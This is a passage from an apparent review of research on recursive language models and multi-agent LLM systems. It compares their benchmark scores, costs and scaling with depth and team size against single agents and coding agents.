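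| OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder | 36.0 | 24.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | GPT-5 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder | 0.1 | 2.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

The plain models scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents didn't fit in their context windows. Some of the CodeQA inputs didn't fit either, and the plain models scored no better on that test than they would have by guessing among four options.

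Compaction was a stronger competitor. With it, GPT-5 scored 70.5% on BrowseComp-Plus and 58.0% on CodeQA, but only 0.1% on OOLONG-Pairs, where a summary loses lines that the answer needs. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1 with the prompt in a file, scored 84.0% on BrowseComp-Plus, 62.0% on CodeQA, 48.0% on OOLONG and 6.5% on OOLONG-Pairs.

GPT-5 with recursive calls at depth 1 cost an average of 11 cents per task on CodeQA, 33 cents on OOLONG-Pairs, 43 cents on OOLONG and 99 cents on BrowseComp-Plus. Using the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls lowered these costs. Zhang and colleagues describe them as comparable with those of other methods, which is fair on the whole. But plain GPT-5 cost 14 cents on OOLONG, so recursion roughly tripled the price there for a gain of 12 points. They didn't test whether a vote among three plain answers, at about the same price, would have gained as much.

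### How much comes from the sub-calls?

On BrowseComp-Plus, storing the prompt in a Python variable (depth 0) raised GPT-5's score from 0 to 88.0%, and sub-calls added only 3.3 points. Without an RLM, OpenCode scored 94.0% when the documents were in a file and zero when they were in its context. Most of the gain on this test therefore comes from keeping the prompt out of the context, and CodeQA shows much the same pattern.

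On OOLONG, GPT-5 scored lower at depth 0, with the scaffold but no sub-calls, than with no scaffold (36.0% against 44.0%). Adding sub-calls raised the depth-0 score by 20 points. Ordinary code can't classify questions by the type of answer they require, so without sub-calls the models resorted to matching keywords, which fails for many questions.

The OOLONG-Pairs results are harder to interpret. The RLM with GPT-5 scored 43.9% at depth 0, while OpenCode scored 4.8% with the prompt in a file, so keeping the prompt outside the model's context can't be the main reason for the RLM's gain. The RLM likely gained because it can return a variable holding thousands of pairs, whereas OpenCode probably had to write them out. That difference doesn't explain everything, because CodeAct, an agent that runs code but reads the prompt in its context, scored 24.7%. Sub-calls added 14 points to the RLM's score.

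In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple (2026) repeated three of the tests with the same two models. The next table shows how many percentage points sub-calls added in each study at depth 1 compared with depth 0.

| Test | Model | Zhang and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-5 | +3.3 | −3.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-Coder | −1.3 | +0.8 |
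| CodeQA | GPT-5 | +4.0 | −5.7 |
| CodeQA | Qwen3-Coder | −10.0 | +6.0 |
| OOLONG | GPT-5 | +20.0 | +2.5 |
| OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder | +4.5 | +6.6 |

On BrowseComp-Plus and CodeQA, every effect of sub-calls changed sign from one study to the other. This is roughly what chance would produce if sub-calls made little difference on those tests. With 50 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about seven points. OOLONG is the only test where sub-calls helped both models in both studies, although GPT-5's gain shrank from 20 points to 2.5.

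Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion is not the main source of the RLM's gains. The table supports this for the two search tests. Their other argument is weaker and relies on SRLM, a system they built that makes eight attempts at each task, keeps those that agree with the most common answer, and picks one using the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. SRLM without sub-calls usually beat an ordinary RLM with sub-calls. They describe this as a comparison under the same time budget, but SRLM's eight attempts ran in parallel, so it could have used more computation in the same time.

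Comparing SRLM with and without sub-calls is more informative, since both versions make eight attempts. Sub-calls raised Qwen3-Coder's scores by 6 to 10 points on all three tests. GPT-5 gained about five points from them on OOLONG, but lost two on BrowseComp-Plus and five on CodeQA. A strong model may need less help with search, while counting thousands of unlabelled entries remains difficult for both models.

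### Coding agents as competitors

Even for counting, a coding agent may do better without sub-calls. In *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared the RLM with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They used GPT-5 in both, tested 200 examples from each benchmark, and gave Codex the text in a file.

| Test | Plain GPT-5 | RLM | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oolong-Synthetic | 59.2% for $1.42 | 64.4% for $0.92 | 71.8% for $0.19 |
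| Oolong-Real | 22.5% for $0.77 | 23.1% for $0.09 | 33.7% for $0.42 |
| LongBench-v2 | 61.0% for $0.43 | 54.0% for $0.36 | 61.5% for $0.13 |

Oolong-Synthetic is the full benchmark from which Zhang and colleagues took their 50 OOLONG tasks. Oolong-Real has similar questions about real transcripts, and LongBench-v2 is a broad set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. When an input was too long for plain GPT-5, Cao and colleagues had it read overlapping sections and combine the answers, so this baseline sometimes used more than one model call.

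In one Oolong-Synthetic task, Codex was given 1,772 sentence pairs and had to find which user had the largest number of contradictory ones. It wrote a rule that looked for words such as "no" and "never", inspected the results, and added patterns for cases the rule had missed. The same keyword method seemed to fail in the RLM at depth 0. Codex may write better rules, and it has more experience with files and command-line tools from its training. The full benchmark may also contain categories that are easier to spot by keyword.

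*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. Its top-level agent writes a script that launches subagents in parallel, and each subagent can search files, run code and launch more subagents. With GPT-5 throughout, this system scored 81.4% on 199 Oolong-Synthetic tasks, about ten points above Codex and 17 above the RLM. This is the best evidence so far that delegation can improve on a coding agent for this kind of task.

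The comparison is not conclusive, because Lumer and colleagues took the scores for Codex and the RLM from Cao and colleagues instead of running those systems themselves. They also used an extra GPT-5 call to put each answer into the required format, which may have allowed some badly formatted answers to be scored as correct. They didn't measure tokens or total cost. Their system allows three levels of recursion by default, but they didn't compare depths, so their result doesn't show whether going beyond the first level helped.

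A smaller model with a short context seems to benefit less from recursive calls. *Context Language Models* (September 2026) tested several methods on BrowseComp-Plus, using Qwen3.6-27B with a 32,000-token limit. The paper's own method scored 59.4%. Codex-style summarising was the best existing method, at about 53%, so the RLM scored no higher than that. With GPT-5, the RLM had beaten compaction by about 20 points on the same benchmark.

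### Does greater depth help?

GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs rose from 58.0% at depth 1 to 65.5% at depth 2 and 76.0% at depth 3. With only 20 tasks, each figure could be off by about ten points, but the score rose steadily from depth 0 onwards, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

GPT-5's other results show little sign of a benefit. Its OOLONG score rose by two points between depth 1 and depth 3, a difference of one task out of 50. Its CodeQA score rose by four points and then fell by eight, and its BrowseComp-Plus score barely changed.

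Qwen3-Coder's results changed much more, and in both directions. On BrowseComp-Plus it rose from 44.7% at depth 1 to 68.0% at depth 2, a gain of 35 questions out of 150. On OOLONG it fell from 48.0% to 26.0%. On CodeQA it got worse with each level, from 66.0% at depth 0, with no sub-calls, to 44.0% at depth 3.

Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's losses to syntax errors, which prevent code from running. Qwen3-Coder made far more of them than GPT-5, even in runs that ended with the right answer. At depth 1 only the top-level model writes code, but at depth 2 the sub-calls write code too and can make the same errors.

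Suppose that an RLM has a 2% chance of returning an unusable result because of bad code. If it makes ten plain calls, the risk stays at 2%. If those ten calls are RLMs as well, all eleven have to work, and the chance of that is

$$0.98^{11} \approx 0.80$$

so the risk is now about 20%.

This can't explain why Qwen3-Coder improved so much on BrowseComp-Plus, where its sub-calls presumably made syntax errors too. The difference may be that a search can succeed as long as the sub-calls that handle the relevant documents work, while a count needs a correct result from every batch. A sub-call with its own Python session can also search a large group of documents instead of reading them all, which is useful on BrowseComp-Plus but does little when every line of a list matters. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

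Raising the depth limit didn't always raise the cost. GPT-5's average cost on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 99 cents with a limit of 1 to 51 cents with a limit of 3. A run may not go as deep as the limit allows, so the scores at a limit of 3 don't measure the effect of going three levels down.

### A reproduction with two other models

Daren Wang's *Think, But Don't Overthink* (March 2026) tested the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 on OOLONG and S-NIAH. S-NIAH is a simple retrieval task in which the model must find a number hidden in a long, irrelevant text.

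| Test | Model | Plain | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retrieval | DeepSeek v3.2 | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Simple retrieval | Kimi K2 | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| OOLONG | DeepSeek v3.2 | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| OOLONG | Kimi K2 | 86.6% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

Depth 2 lowered accuracy in three of the four cases and left it unchanged in the other. It also took far longer. On a retrieval question that required finding one number, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds with no scaffold, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Kimi K2 took 545.5 seconds at depth 2.

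The accuracy figures are much less certain than the times. Each comes from a single run on 20 questions. DeepSeek's drop on OOLONG between depth 1 and depth 2 equals less than two questions, Kimi K2's equals one, and the drop in retrieval equals three. Any of these could easily be chance. The fall from 100% to 70% in retrieval equals six questions and is harder to dismiss as chance, but it compares depth 2 with no scaffold.

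DeepSeek's score of zero on OOLONG is misleading too. According to the paper's appendix, the model had found the answers but wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. The rise from 0 to 42.1% at depth 1 may therefore have come mostly from the scaffold making the model format some of its answers correctly, and it is not good evidence that recursion helped the model understand the list.

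One of the retrieval failures may also have come from the test itself. The question asked for the "special magic numbers for unknown" in the text, and DeepSeek at depth 2 answered with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. Physicists call these magic numbers because atomic nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are unusually stable. Daren Wang concludes that deep recursion made the model lose track of the text, but "unknown" looks like an unfilled blank in a template. A model with the text could still pick out the only hidden number, while a sub-call that received the question without the right passage could do little but guess.

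### Where the two studies really disagree

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. All three open models did worse on OOLONG at depth 2 than at depth 1, while GPT-5 gained half a point. Depth helped GPT-5 most clearly on OOLONG-Pairs and Qwen3-Coder most clearly on BrowseComp-Plus, but Daren Wang tested neither benchmark. The evidence suggests that depth is risky for counting tasks when the model often makes mistakes running the scaffold, but it doesn't show that depth 2 is harmful in general.

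The prompts may have caused some of those mistakes. Zhang and colleagues wrote their instructions for GPT-5 and had to adjust them for Qwen3-Coder. Daren Wang mentions no such adjustment for DeepSeek or Kimi K2. He had to change the software for Kimi K2, though. That model puts markers around its reasoning, and the software couldn't find the answers among them, so every recursive run failed until he removed the markers.

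Daren Wang's inputs were also shorter, with OOLONG lists of 1,000 to 65,000 tokens, compared with 131,000 for Zhang and colleagues. The plain models could already solve the retrieval task perfectly, so a scaffold couldn't raise their score but could introduce new errors.

### When the input already fits

An RLM should help less when a model can read the whole input reliably, and several results suggest this. *Oolong* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports that plain GPT-5 scored 85.6% with 8,000 tokens and 46.4% with 128,000, which leaves much more room for improvement at the longer length. Zhang and colleagues found that the RLM consistently beat plain GPT-5 on their tests once inputs exceeded about 16,000 tokens. Alizadeh and colleagues tested a wider set of tasks and found that the RLM often did worse than the plain model below 131,000 tokens.

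The type of task probably explains part of this difference. Alizadeh and colleagues found that recursion helped more with code and structured data than with ordinary documents and past conversations, where understanding one passage may require reading the rest. This fits Cao and colleagues' results on LongBench-v2, where the RLM scored seven points below plain GPT-5. Better models should also raise the threshold. Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.4% on Oolong-Synthetic at 128,000 tokens with no scaffold, 16 points above GPT-5.

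The worst result came from tests on legal and policy rules. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) had models calculate taxes and airline baggage fees from long sets of rules full of cross-references and exceptions. GPT-5.1 got 86.3% of the baggage questions right with the rules in its context and 12.5% as an RLM. Its score on the tax calculations fell from 54.3% to 11.4%, but hardly changed on yes-or-no questions about whether a tax rule applied.

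Keeping the rules outside the context can't be the main problem, because another agent that read them from a file scored 88.9% on the baggage questions. Splitting them up is a more likely cause. A sub-call given the fee for a third bag may not be given the exemption for certain passengers several pages later. But Dou and colleagues also limited the RLM to ten steps, half the default in the DSPy software they used, and turned off GPT-5.1's extended reasoning. Their breakdown of errors doesn't cover the RLM, so it is unclear how many runs failed because of bad reasoning and how many because they ran out of steps.

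### Problems that need long reasoning

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a benchmark that requires long reasoning but doesn't have long prompts. Each problem consists of many smaller ones that depend on each other. They gave the model the RLM scaffold at depth 1 and, in a separate test, added the detailed procedure described earlier, which they call decomposition hints.

| Domain | Plain | Plain with hints | RLM | RLM with hints |
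|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 37.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 27.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 32.0% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 19.1% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 30.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| All | 38.7% | 28.6% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

The overall score rose from 38.7% to 50.6%, mostly because of gains in logic and chess. In mathematics, however, the RLM without hints scored about four fifths lower than the plain model, and in computer science it scored nearly three quarters lower.

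In those domains, a short program can search through possibilities or keep track of a board without mistakes, and the plain model couldn't run code. Much of the gain may therefore come from Python. Zhang and colleagues report no depth-0 result for this benchmark, so we don't know how much the sub-calls themselves contributed.

Without the hints, the model apparently tried to solve whole mathematics problems with its own code instead of delegating parts of them to sub-calls, the opposite of what Qwen3-Coder did on OOLONG. This reading comes from the hints, which contain instructions for the top-level model to do no mathematics itself and to leave every smaller problem to a sub-call. They also contain a warning that thinking harder in the Python session scores about 0% on these problems.

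With the hints, the RLM scored 32.0% in mathematics, slightly below the 37.0% that the plain model scored with similar hints. The written plan seems to have been the deciding factor there. In logic, the same kind of plan lowered the plain model's score from 53.6% to 19.1% but raised the RLM's to 99.0%. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model without a Python session gets confused when it tries to carry out such a plan in one chain of thought.

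The best score, 65.6%, therefore comes from a model that followed a human plan written for this kind of problem. The results table doesn't list costs, which would be useful because one of the plan's checks is to solve the same small problem twice and compare the answers.

### Runs that don't know when to stop

An RLM that goes wrong can put a model call inside a loop, whereas a faulty chain of thought uses up tokens until it reaches a limit. Before Zhang and colleagues added their warning, Qwen3-Coder made thousands of sub-calls for basic tasks. It still averaged about 500 on the OOLONG tasks it got right, far more than GPT-5.

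In one of these, Qwen3-Coder had to compare how often two categories occurred among 3,182 questions, and the instructions told it not to estimate. Its last recorded step made 382 sub-calls, but the code covered only the first 1,000 questions, and the answer happened to be right.

Checking can also go on too long. The run that regenerated its list of user pairs five times and then returned a different answer cost $1.12, close to Qwen3-Coder's average of $1.02 on OOLONG-Pairs at depth 1. Zhang and colleagues often saw Qwen3-Coder repeat its checks like this. DeepSeek v3.2 did something similar in Daren Wang's test when asked which of two categories was more common. It spent more than 12 minutes labelling questions, counting them and checking the results, then returned all of its working instead of the one-line answer.

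Other runs fail because the model marks the wrong text as its final answer. The RLM detects a final answer by a marker in the model's output, but models sometimes put the marker around a plan for their next step, and the scaffold returns that plan to the user. Kimi K2 worked on one OOLONG question for 20 minutes and returned the Python code that would have printed the answer. Zhang and colleagues added small safeguards, but they expect the problem to persist until developers train models to use the scaffold.

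The software can fail as well. *π²* (2026), a paper on training models for long inputs, compared its trained model with the public RLM package and reports that more than half of the results were incomplete because the context overflowed. The RLM still scored higher on Oolong, 41.6% to 33.3%, but with so many incomplete results the comparison is weak evidence about either method.

Zhang and colleagues found that the median RLM run with GPT-5 was cheaper than the median plain run, but the average was higher because a few runs took a long time to reach an answer. On OOLONG at depth 2, GPT-5 cost $1.10 on average with a standard deviation of $3.25. The figures would be about the same if 47 of the 50 runs had cost 30 cents and the other three $14 each. A company that uses the scaffold thousands of times will therefore pay for some expensive runs, even though any single run will probably be cheap.

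## Do several agents beat one agent at the same cost?

An orchestrator and its subagents usually use more tokens than a single agent on the same task. If they score higher, the reason may be the division of labour or the extra computation, which a single agent could also have used.

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's *Claude Research* of 2025, which uses a lead agent and subagents, scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on the company's internal research test. The gain is relative, so a score of 40% would have become 76%. The system also used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent, and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat, so the result doesn't show whether several agents beat one at the same cost. Epoch AI attributes many of the improvements in systems like this to the extra tokens, but adds that the models of the time could not have used so many within one context. On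 that view, the subagents helped partly by making a larger token budget usable.

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a later guide for programmers, estimates that several agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks. The extra tokens are used to give each agent a copy of the same background, send messages between agents and summarise their results. In one experiment, a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the software.

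Delegation did cut the search results that the models read in the earlier five-book example, from 150,000 tokens to 50,000, but each subagent there made only one search and wrote one line. Real subagents also read their own instructions and tool descriptions, and may search several times. Providers also discount text they have already processed, so a single agent's rereading costs less than the token count suggests.

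### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, splits a team's apparent gain into two parts:

$$p_{\text{team}} - p_{\text{single}} = [\,p_{\text{team}} - f(B)\,] + [\,f(B) - p_{\text{single}}\,]$$

Here $p$ is accuracy, $B$ is the computation the team used, and $f(B)$ is the best accuracy achievable with the same computation if no agent reads another's work. The first bracket is the effect of coordination, and the second is the effect of using more computation.

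In a debate experiment by Choi and colleagues (2025), which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, single answers were right 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. A simple vote among the answers that the five agents gave before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. The debate therefore used more tokens than the vote and lowered accuracy by 3.2 points.

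Nobody can measure $f(B)$ exactly, because that would mean trying every possible way to use the budget, but individual comparisons are still informative. If a single agent or a vote does as well as the team with no more computation, the team has no advantage on that test. A comparison can show that the team has an advantage only if the single agent or vote gets at least as much computation as the team.

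Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reviewed nine published studies, five of which compared teams with both a single answer and repeated sampling. Teams beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they did not beat repeated sampling. That proportion is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because six of the nine studies were sceptical tests of claims for teams. Most of the 53 wins over a single answer were also small enough to be chance, and several of the studies tested debate, where every agent works on the whole question.

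### Equal thinking, no tools

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single agents and multi-agent systems using the same number of thinking tokens, which are reasoning tokens and exclude the prompt and final answer. They tested four models without tools on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as the birthplace of a certain film's director.

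In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, one worker handled each step, and another call combined the results. In the debating team, two agents answered and criticised each other before another call chose the answer. These are the average scores over all the models and both sets of questions:

| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debating team |
|---|---|---|---|
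| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

A limit of 100 tokens was too small for useful reasoning in any design, so the teams' lead at that limit means little. The single agent led from 500 tokens upwards, but its lead over the debating team shrank from three points at 1,000 tokens to less than one at 10,000. The single agent also often used fewer tokens than it was allowed. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about half as much reasoning alone as it did in the sequential team.

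Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. If $Y$ is the right answer, $C$ is everything that a single agent can read, and $M$ is a set of messages written from $C$, then

$$I(Y;\,C) \ge I(Y;\,M)$$

Like a chain of thought, the messages can't add information about the answer, though this again assumes an ideal reader. Tran and Kiela damaged the text to test what happens when a model uses its context less well. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, the sequential team overtook the single agent, but the single agent stayed ahead when they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics.

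The inequality doesn't rule out a gain for a research team, because search results can add facts that were not in $C$.

Other theorems favour teams. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) traces the disagreement to the sceptics' assumption that an agent's accuracy at each step doesn't depend on how much text is in its context. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a single agent's chance of a mistake rises steadily from 0.5% at the first step to 2% at the last as its context fills up. It finishes without a mistake about 78% of the time. Five subagents that do four steps each, with a 0.5% chance of a mistake at every step, would succeed about 90% of the time if they passed on everything that mattered. If they have a 3% chance of losing something essential at each of the four handoffs, their success rate is 80%, slightly better than the single agent's. If that chance is 5%, their success rate is 74%,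 which is worse.

### Teams with tools

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a much broader experiment with agents that use tools. It covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using the same prompts and tools:

- separate agents, whose answers a final step joined together without comparing them
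- an orchestrator that divided the work among subagents and checked their results
- agents that debated with each other
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and direct messages between the subagents

The next table gives average success rates for the single agent and two of the teams on four benchmarks. Finance Agent consists of questions a junior analyst might be given, Workbench of office tasks such as managing email and calendars, Terminal-Bench of command-line tasks, and PlanCraft of tasks that involve making items in the game Minecraft.

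| Benchmark | One agent | Orchestrator and subagents | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Workbench | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| PlanCraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

The debating agents did slightly better than the single agent on Workbench (66%) and BrowseComp-Plus (35%). Across all benchmarks and team designs, the teams averaged 0.3% worse than a single agent in relative terms, with results ranging from 70% worse to 81% better.

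Run records help explain the extremes. For a finance question, one subagent could look into news and regulation, another could read company filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three actions: it looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. The team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three agents. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the crafting agent had anything useful to do.

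Several figures in Kim and colleagues' paper conflict with its description of the budgets as equal, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The single agent could take at most ten steps, while three subagents with three steps each in up to five rounds could take 45. The figures for successes per thousand tokens also imply that the orchestrator's team used about three times as many tokens as the single agent. The paper gives the teams' overhead as 58% to 515%, but these percentages match the teams' extra turns, so they don't measure extra tokens.

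If the teams did have more tokens than the single agent, their losses are more convincing, but their gain in finance is less certain, because a single agent with three times the tokens might have closed part of the gap. Closing all of it would have taken a 28-point gain, which seems unlikely given how little extra effort helped in most of the experiments described earlier. The coding and terminal results are weak evidence either way, since each combination had only 20 tasks.

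The paper's figures for error amplification are easy to misread. They are 17.2 for separate agents, 7.8 for debating agents, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for the team with an orchestrator. This does not mean that separate agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues estimated these figures from the tokens in the records of each run, as a measure of the extra work that failures of coordination caused. The ratio of failure rates is much smaller. Separate agents succeeded 37.0% of the time on average and single agents 46.6%, which gives

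$$\frac{1 - 0.370}{1 - 0.466} \approx 1.18$$

For the team with an orchestrator, the same ratio is about 1.01. In the researchers' statistical model, error amplification did not significantly predict success once the other measures were included. An orchestrator that checks results probably catches some mistakes, but the 17.2 figure doesn't measure how often the final answer is wrong.

### Swarms at equal cost

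In an agent swarm, an orchestrator decides during the run how many subagents to create and what each should do. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks of eight kinds. For four of these kinds, it also tested a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent that kept reasoning and revising until it had cost as much money as a swarm directed by the same model.

The swarm still beat the single agent on three of the four tasks. On writing long surveys from several papers, the single agent scored 26.2 out of 100 with its usual budget and 31.3 with the larger one, while the swarm scored 40.5. The larger budget therefore closed about a third of the gap. The swarm also did better on questions about large sets of documents and on web searches that fill in a table, but not on finding the causes of computer failures, where it scored only 2.0.

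This is some of the best evidence for delegation at equal cost, but it has two weaknesses. The orchestrator could choose among six models for its subagents, so part of the gain may come from combining different models. The document sets also averaged more than 200,000 tokens, roughly the limit of Haiku's context window, which gave delegation an obvious advantage. Recursive language models had a similar advantage on inputs too long for GPT-5's context window.

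*At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) reports that a team of agents did no better than a single agent with the same number of model calls on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Even when the team got two to three times as much computation as the single agent, both completed 73.9% of the 134 tasks. Each task is a short sequence of steps, with little to divide among agents. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compared seven ways of organising GPT-4.1 on ten benchmarks and also found that the results depended on the task, but it did not hold the number of tokens equal.

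Swarms can also save time. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 is one of the models whose makers offer a swarm, and in SwarmBench it kept more subagents running at once than any other orchestrator. That didn't make it the fastest or the most accurate. Gao and colleagues measured the time saved as

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{total time of all model and tool calls}}{\text{elapsed time}}$$

Kimi's gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer subagents at once. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain while running only a moderate number at once. Kimi's average score over the eight kinds of task was 32.8, against 50.5 for GPT-5.4. The researchers ran all the models in their own scaffold, so Kimi may do better in its maker's scaffold.

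This measure compares a swarm with the same calls made one after another, but a single agent might not need all those calls. If one agent takes 20 minutes and a swarm's calls add up to 100 minutes, a gain of four brings the swarm down to 25 minutes, which is still slower than the single agent. This is how parallel calls could cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries in *Claude Research*, even though Anthropic's guide warns that several agents often take longer overall than one. If the subagents don't run in parallel, the swarm uses extra tokens without saving time, as Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) points out.

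### A search for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) compares two ways of using agents to find security flaws in software, a task that is easy to divide. In the first, 45 agents with the same prompt and a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. In the second, simpler method, each agent searched an assigned section of code without contact with the others.

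With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. But the coordinated agents could search anywhere, and they found roughly half of their flaws outside the core directories to which the independent agents were restricted. Counting only flaws in those directories, the coordinated agents found about five per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable with the independent agents' rate.

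Much of the advantage therefore came from the freedom to choose where to search, which a single agent could also have. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so the coordinated agents missed nine of the 21 that the others found, despite using four times as many tokens. Someone who wants to find as many flaws as possible may do better to run both methods than to choose the more efficient one. The coordinated agents also built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects this sort of coordination to prevail in future.

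### The case for fewer agents

Epoch AI argues more broadly that parallel agents finish sooner, each have only their own part of the task in context, and can try different strategies when nobody knows in advance which will work. It also believes that most economically important tasks can be divided into parts that need little shared information, though it calls the proportion an open problem.

Anthropic's advice to its customers in October 2026 mostly favors a single agent instead. *Building agents* (2026) recommends folding many subagents into one main loop, especially those that only classify requests, make plans or cover a single subject. The single agent then loads instructions and tools when a task calls for them. In comparisons across several companies' systems, this design frequently gave better results than subagents did, and often cost less and responded faster. At one company, using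 about a dozen specialist subagents behind a single customer-facing service made the service slower, and the company struggled to keep its tone consistent.

This advice draws on customer deployments, not on a controlled experiment. Companies often start with one agent per department, and such a system may do badly because of how the company divided the work. The advice therefore applies more to customer service than to research or searches for flaws. Anthropic still recommends subagents when a full context measurably harms performance, when several tasks can run in parallel, or when one agent has trouble with conflicting instructions or too many tools. It also still uses them in its own research system.

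### Which tasks favour several agents

Whether the parts of a task are independent seems to matter most. This separates the finance questions from PlanCraft, and it explains why Anthropic's agents could search for flaws together but struggled to build a game. In the game experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents worked on shared code for 12 hours. With two of the older models, the share of proposed changes that reached the finished program fell steeply as the group grew. Some newer models avoided this problem by rarely working on each other's files, but the games were poor in every case.

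Even when a task has separate parts, it can require one agent to see all the facts. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, five copies of a small Llama model each had some of the evidence for a choice among four options. After a debate that used 23,604 tokens, they were right 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing. One call with all the evidence used 777 tokens and was right 92.5% of the time. Better models reduce this loss but don't eliminate it. In a similar test, groups of four Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

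Delegating also helps when a subagent reads a lot and reports little, as in the example of the five books. Anthropic's guide suggests delegating when a subtask produces more than about 1,000 tokens that are mostly irrelevant to the rest of the work.

A low success rate for the single agent may be another sign that a team will help, but it is a less reliable one. Kim and colleagues found that more agents tend to make results worse when the single agent's success rate is above about 45%, and they call this their most robust finding. But the part of their analysis that held up best shows only that teams do well on tasks where single agents do well. The evidence that additional agents help less on such tasks was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for having only six benchmarks. The single agent's success rate was also almost the same on Finance Agent (35%) and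 Terminal-Bench (34%), yet the orchestrator's team scored 28 points higher than the single agent on Finance Agent and about seven points lower on Terminal-Bench.

Even on a suitable task, adding agents eventually stops helping. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, in teams that debated, did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. Total token use kept rising as the teams grew, so a team of eight does not necessarily use the fewest tokens to reach a given result.

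The evidence is mixed on whether having many tools favors using several agents. Anthropic suggests specialist agents when a single agent has more than about 20 tools and chooses badly among them, but Kim and colleagues found that the inefficiency of teams hurt more on tasks with many tools. Their finding depends heavily on Workbench, the only benchmark with as many as 16 tools, and the finding also lost statistical significance under the stricter analysis. Before splitting up the agent, a programmer can try letting it search for the tools it needs instead of reading every tool's description at the start. Anthropic reports that this can cut token use by up to 85% and improves the choice of tools.

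## What is lost when one model instructs another?

A subagent gets information about its task only from the orchestrator's instruction, and it returns only its answer. Stojanovska and colleagues measured how delegation affects accuracy on simple look-up tasks like the five-book example. It usually lowered accuracy, especially on facts newer than the model's training, although one of their four models often did better with it.

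### The same questions in four set-ups

Stojanovska and colleagues gave each question to a model in four ways:

- with no tools
- as a single agent that could search the web and open pages
- as an orchestrator that had to delegate every part (forced delegation)
- as an orchestrator that could delegate a part or answer it from memory (optional delegation)

The orchestrators couldn't search. Their subagents ran on the same model as the orchestrator and had the same two tools as the single agent.

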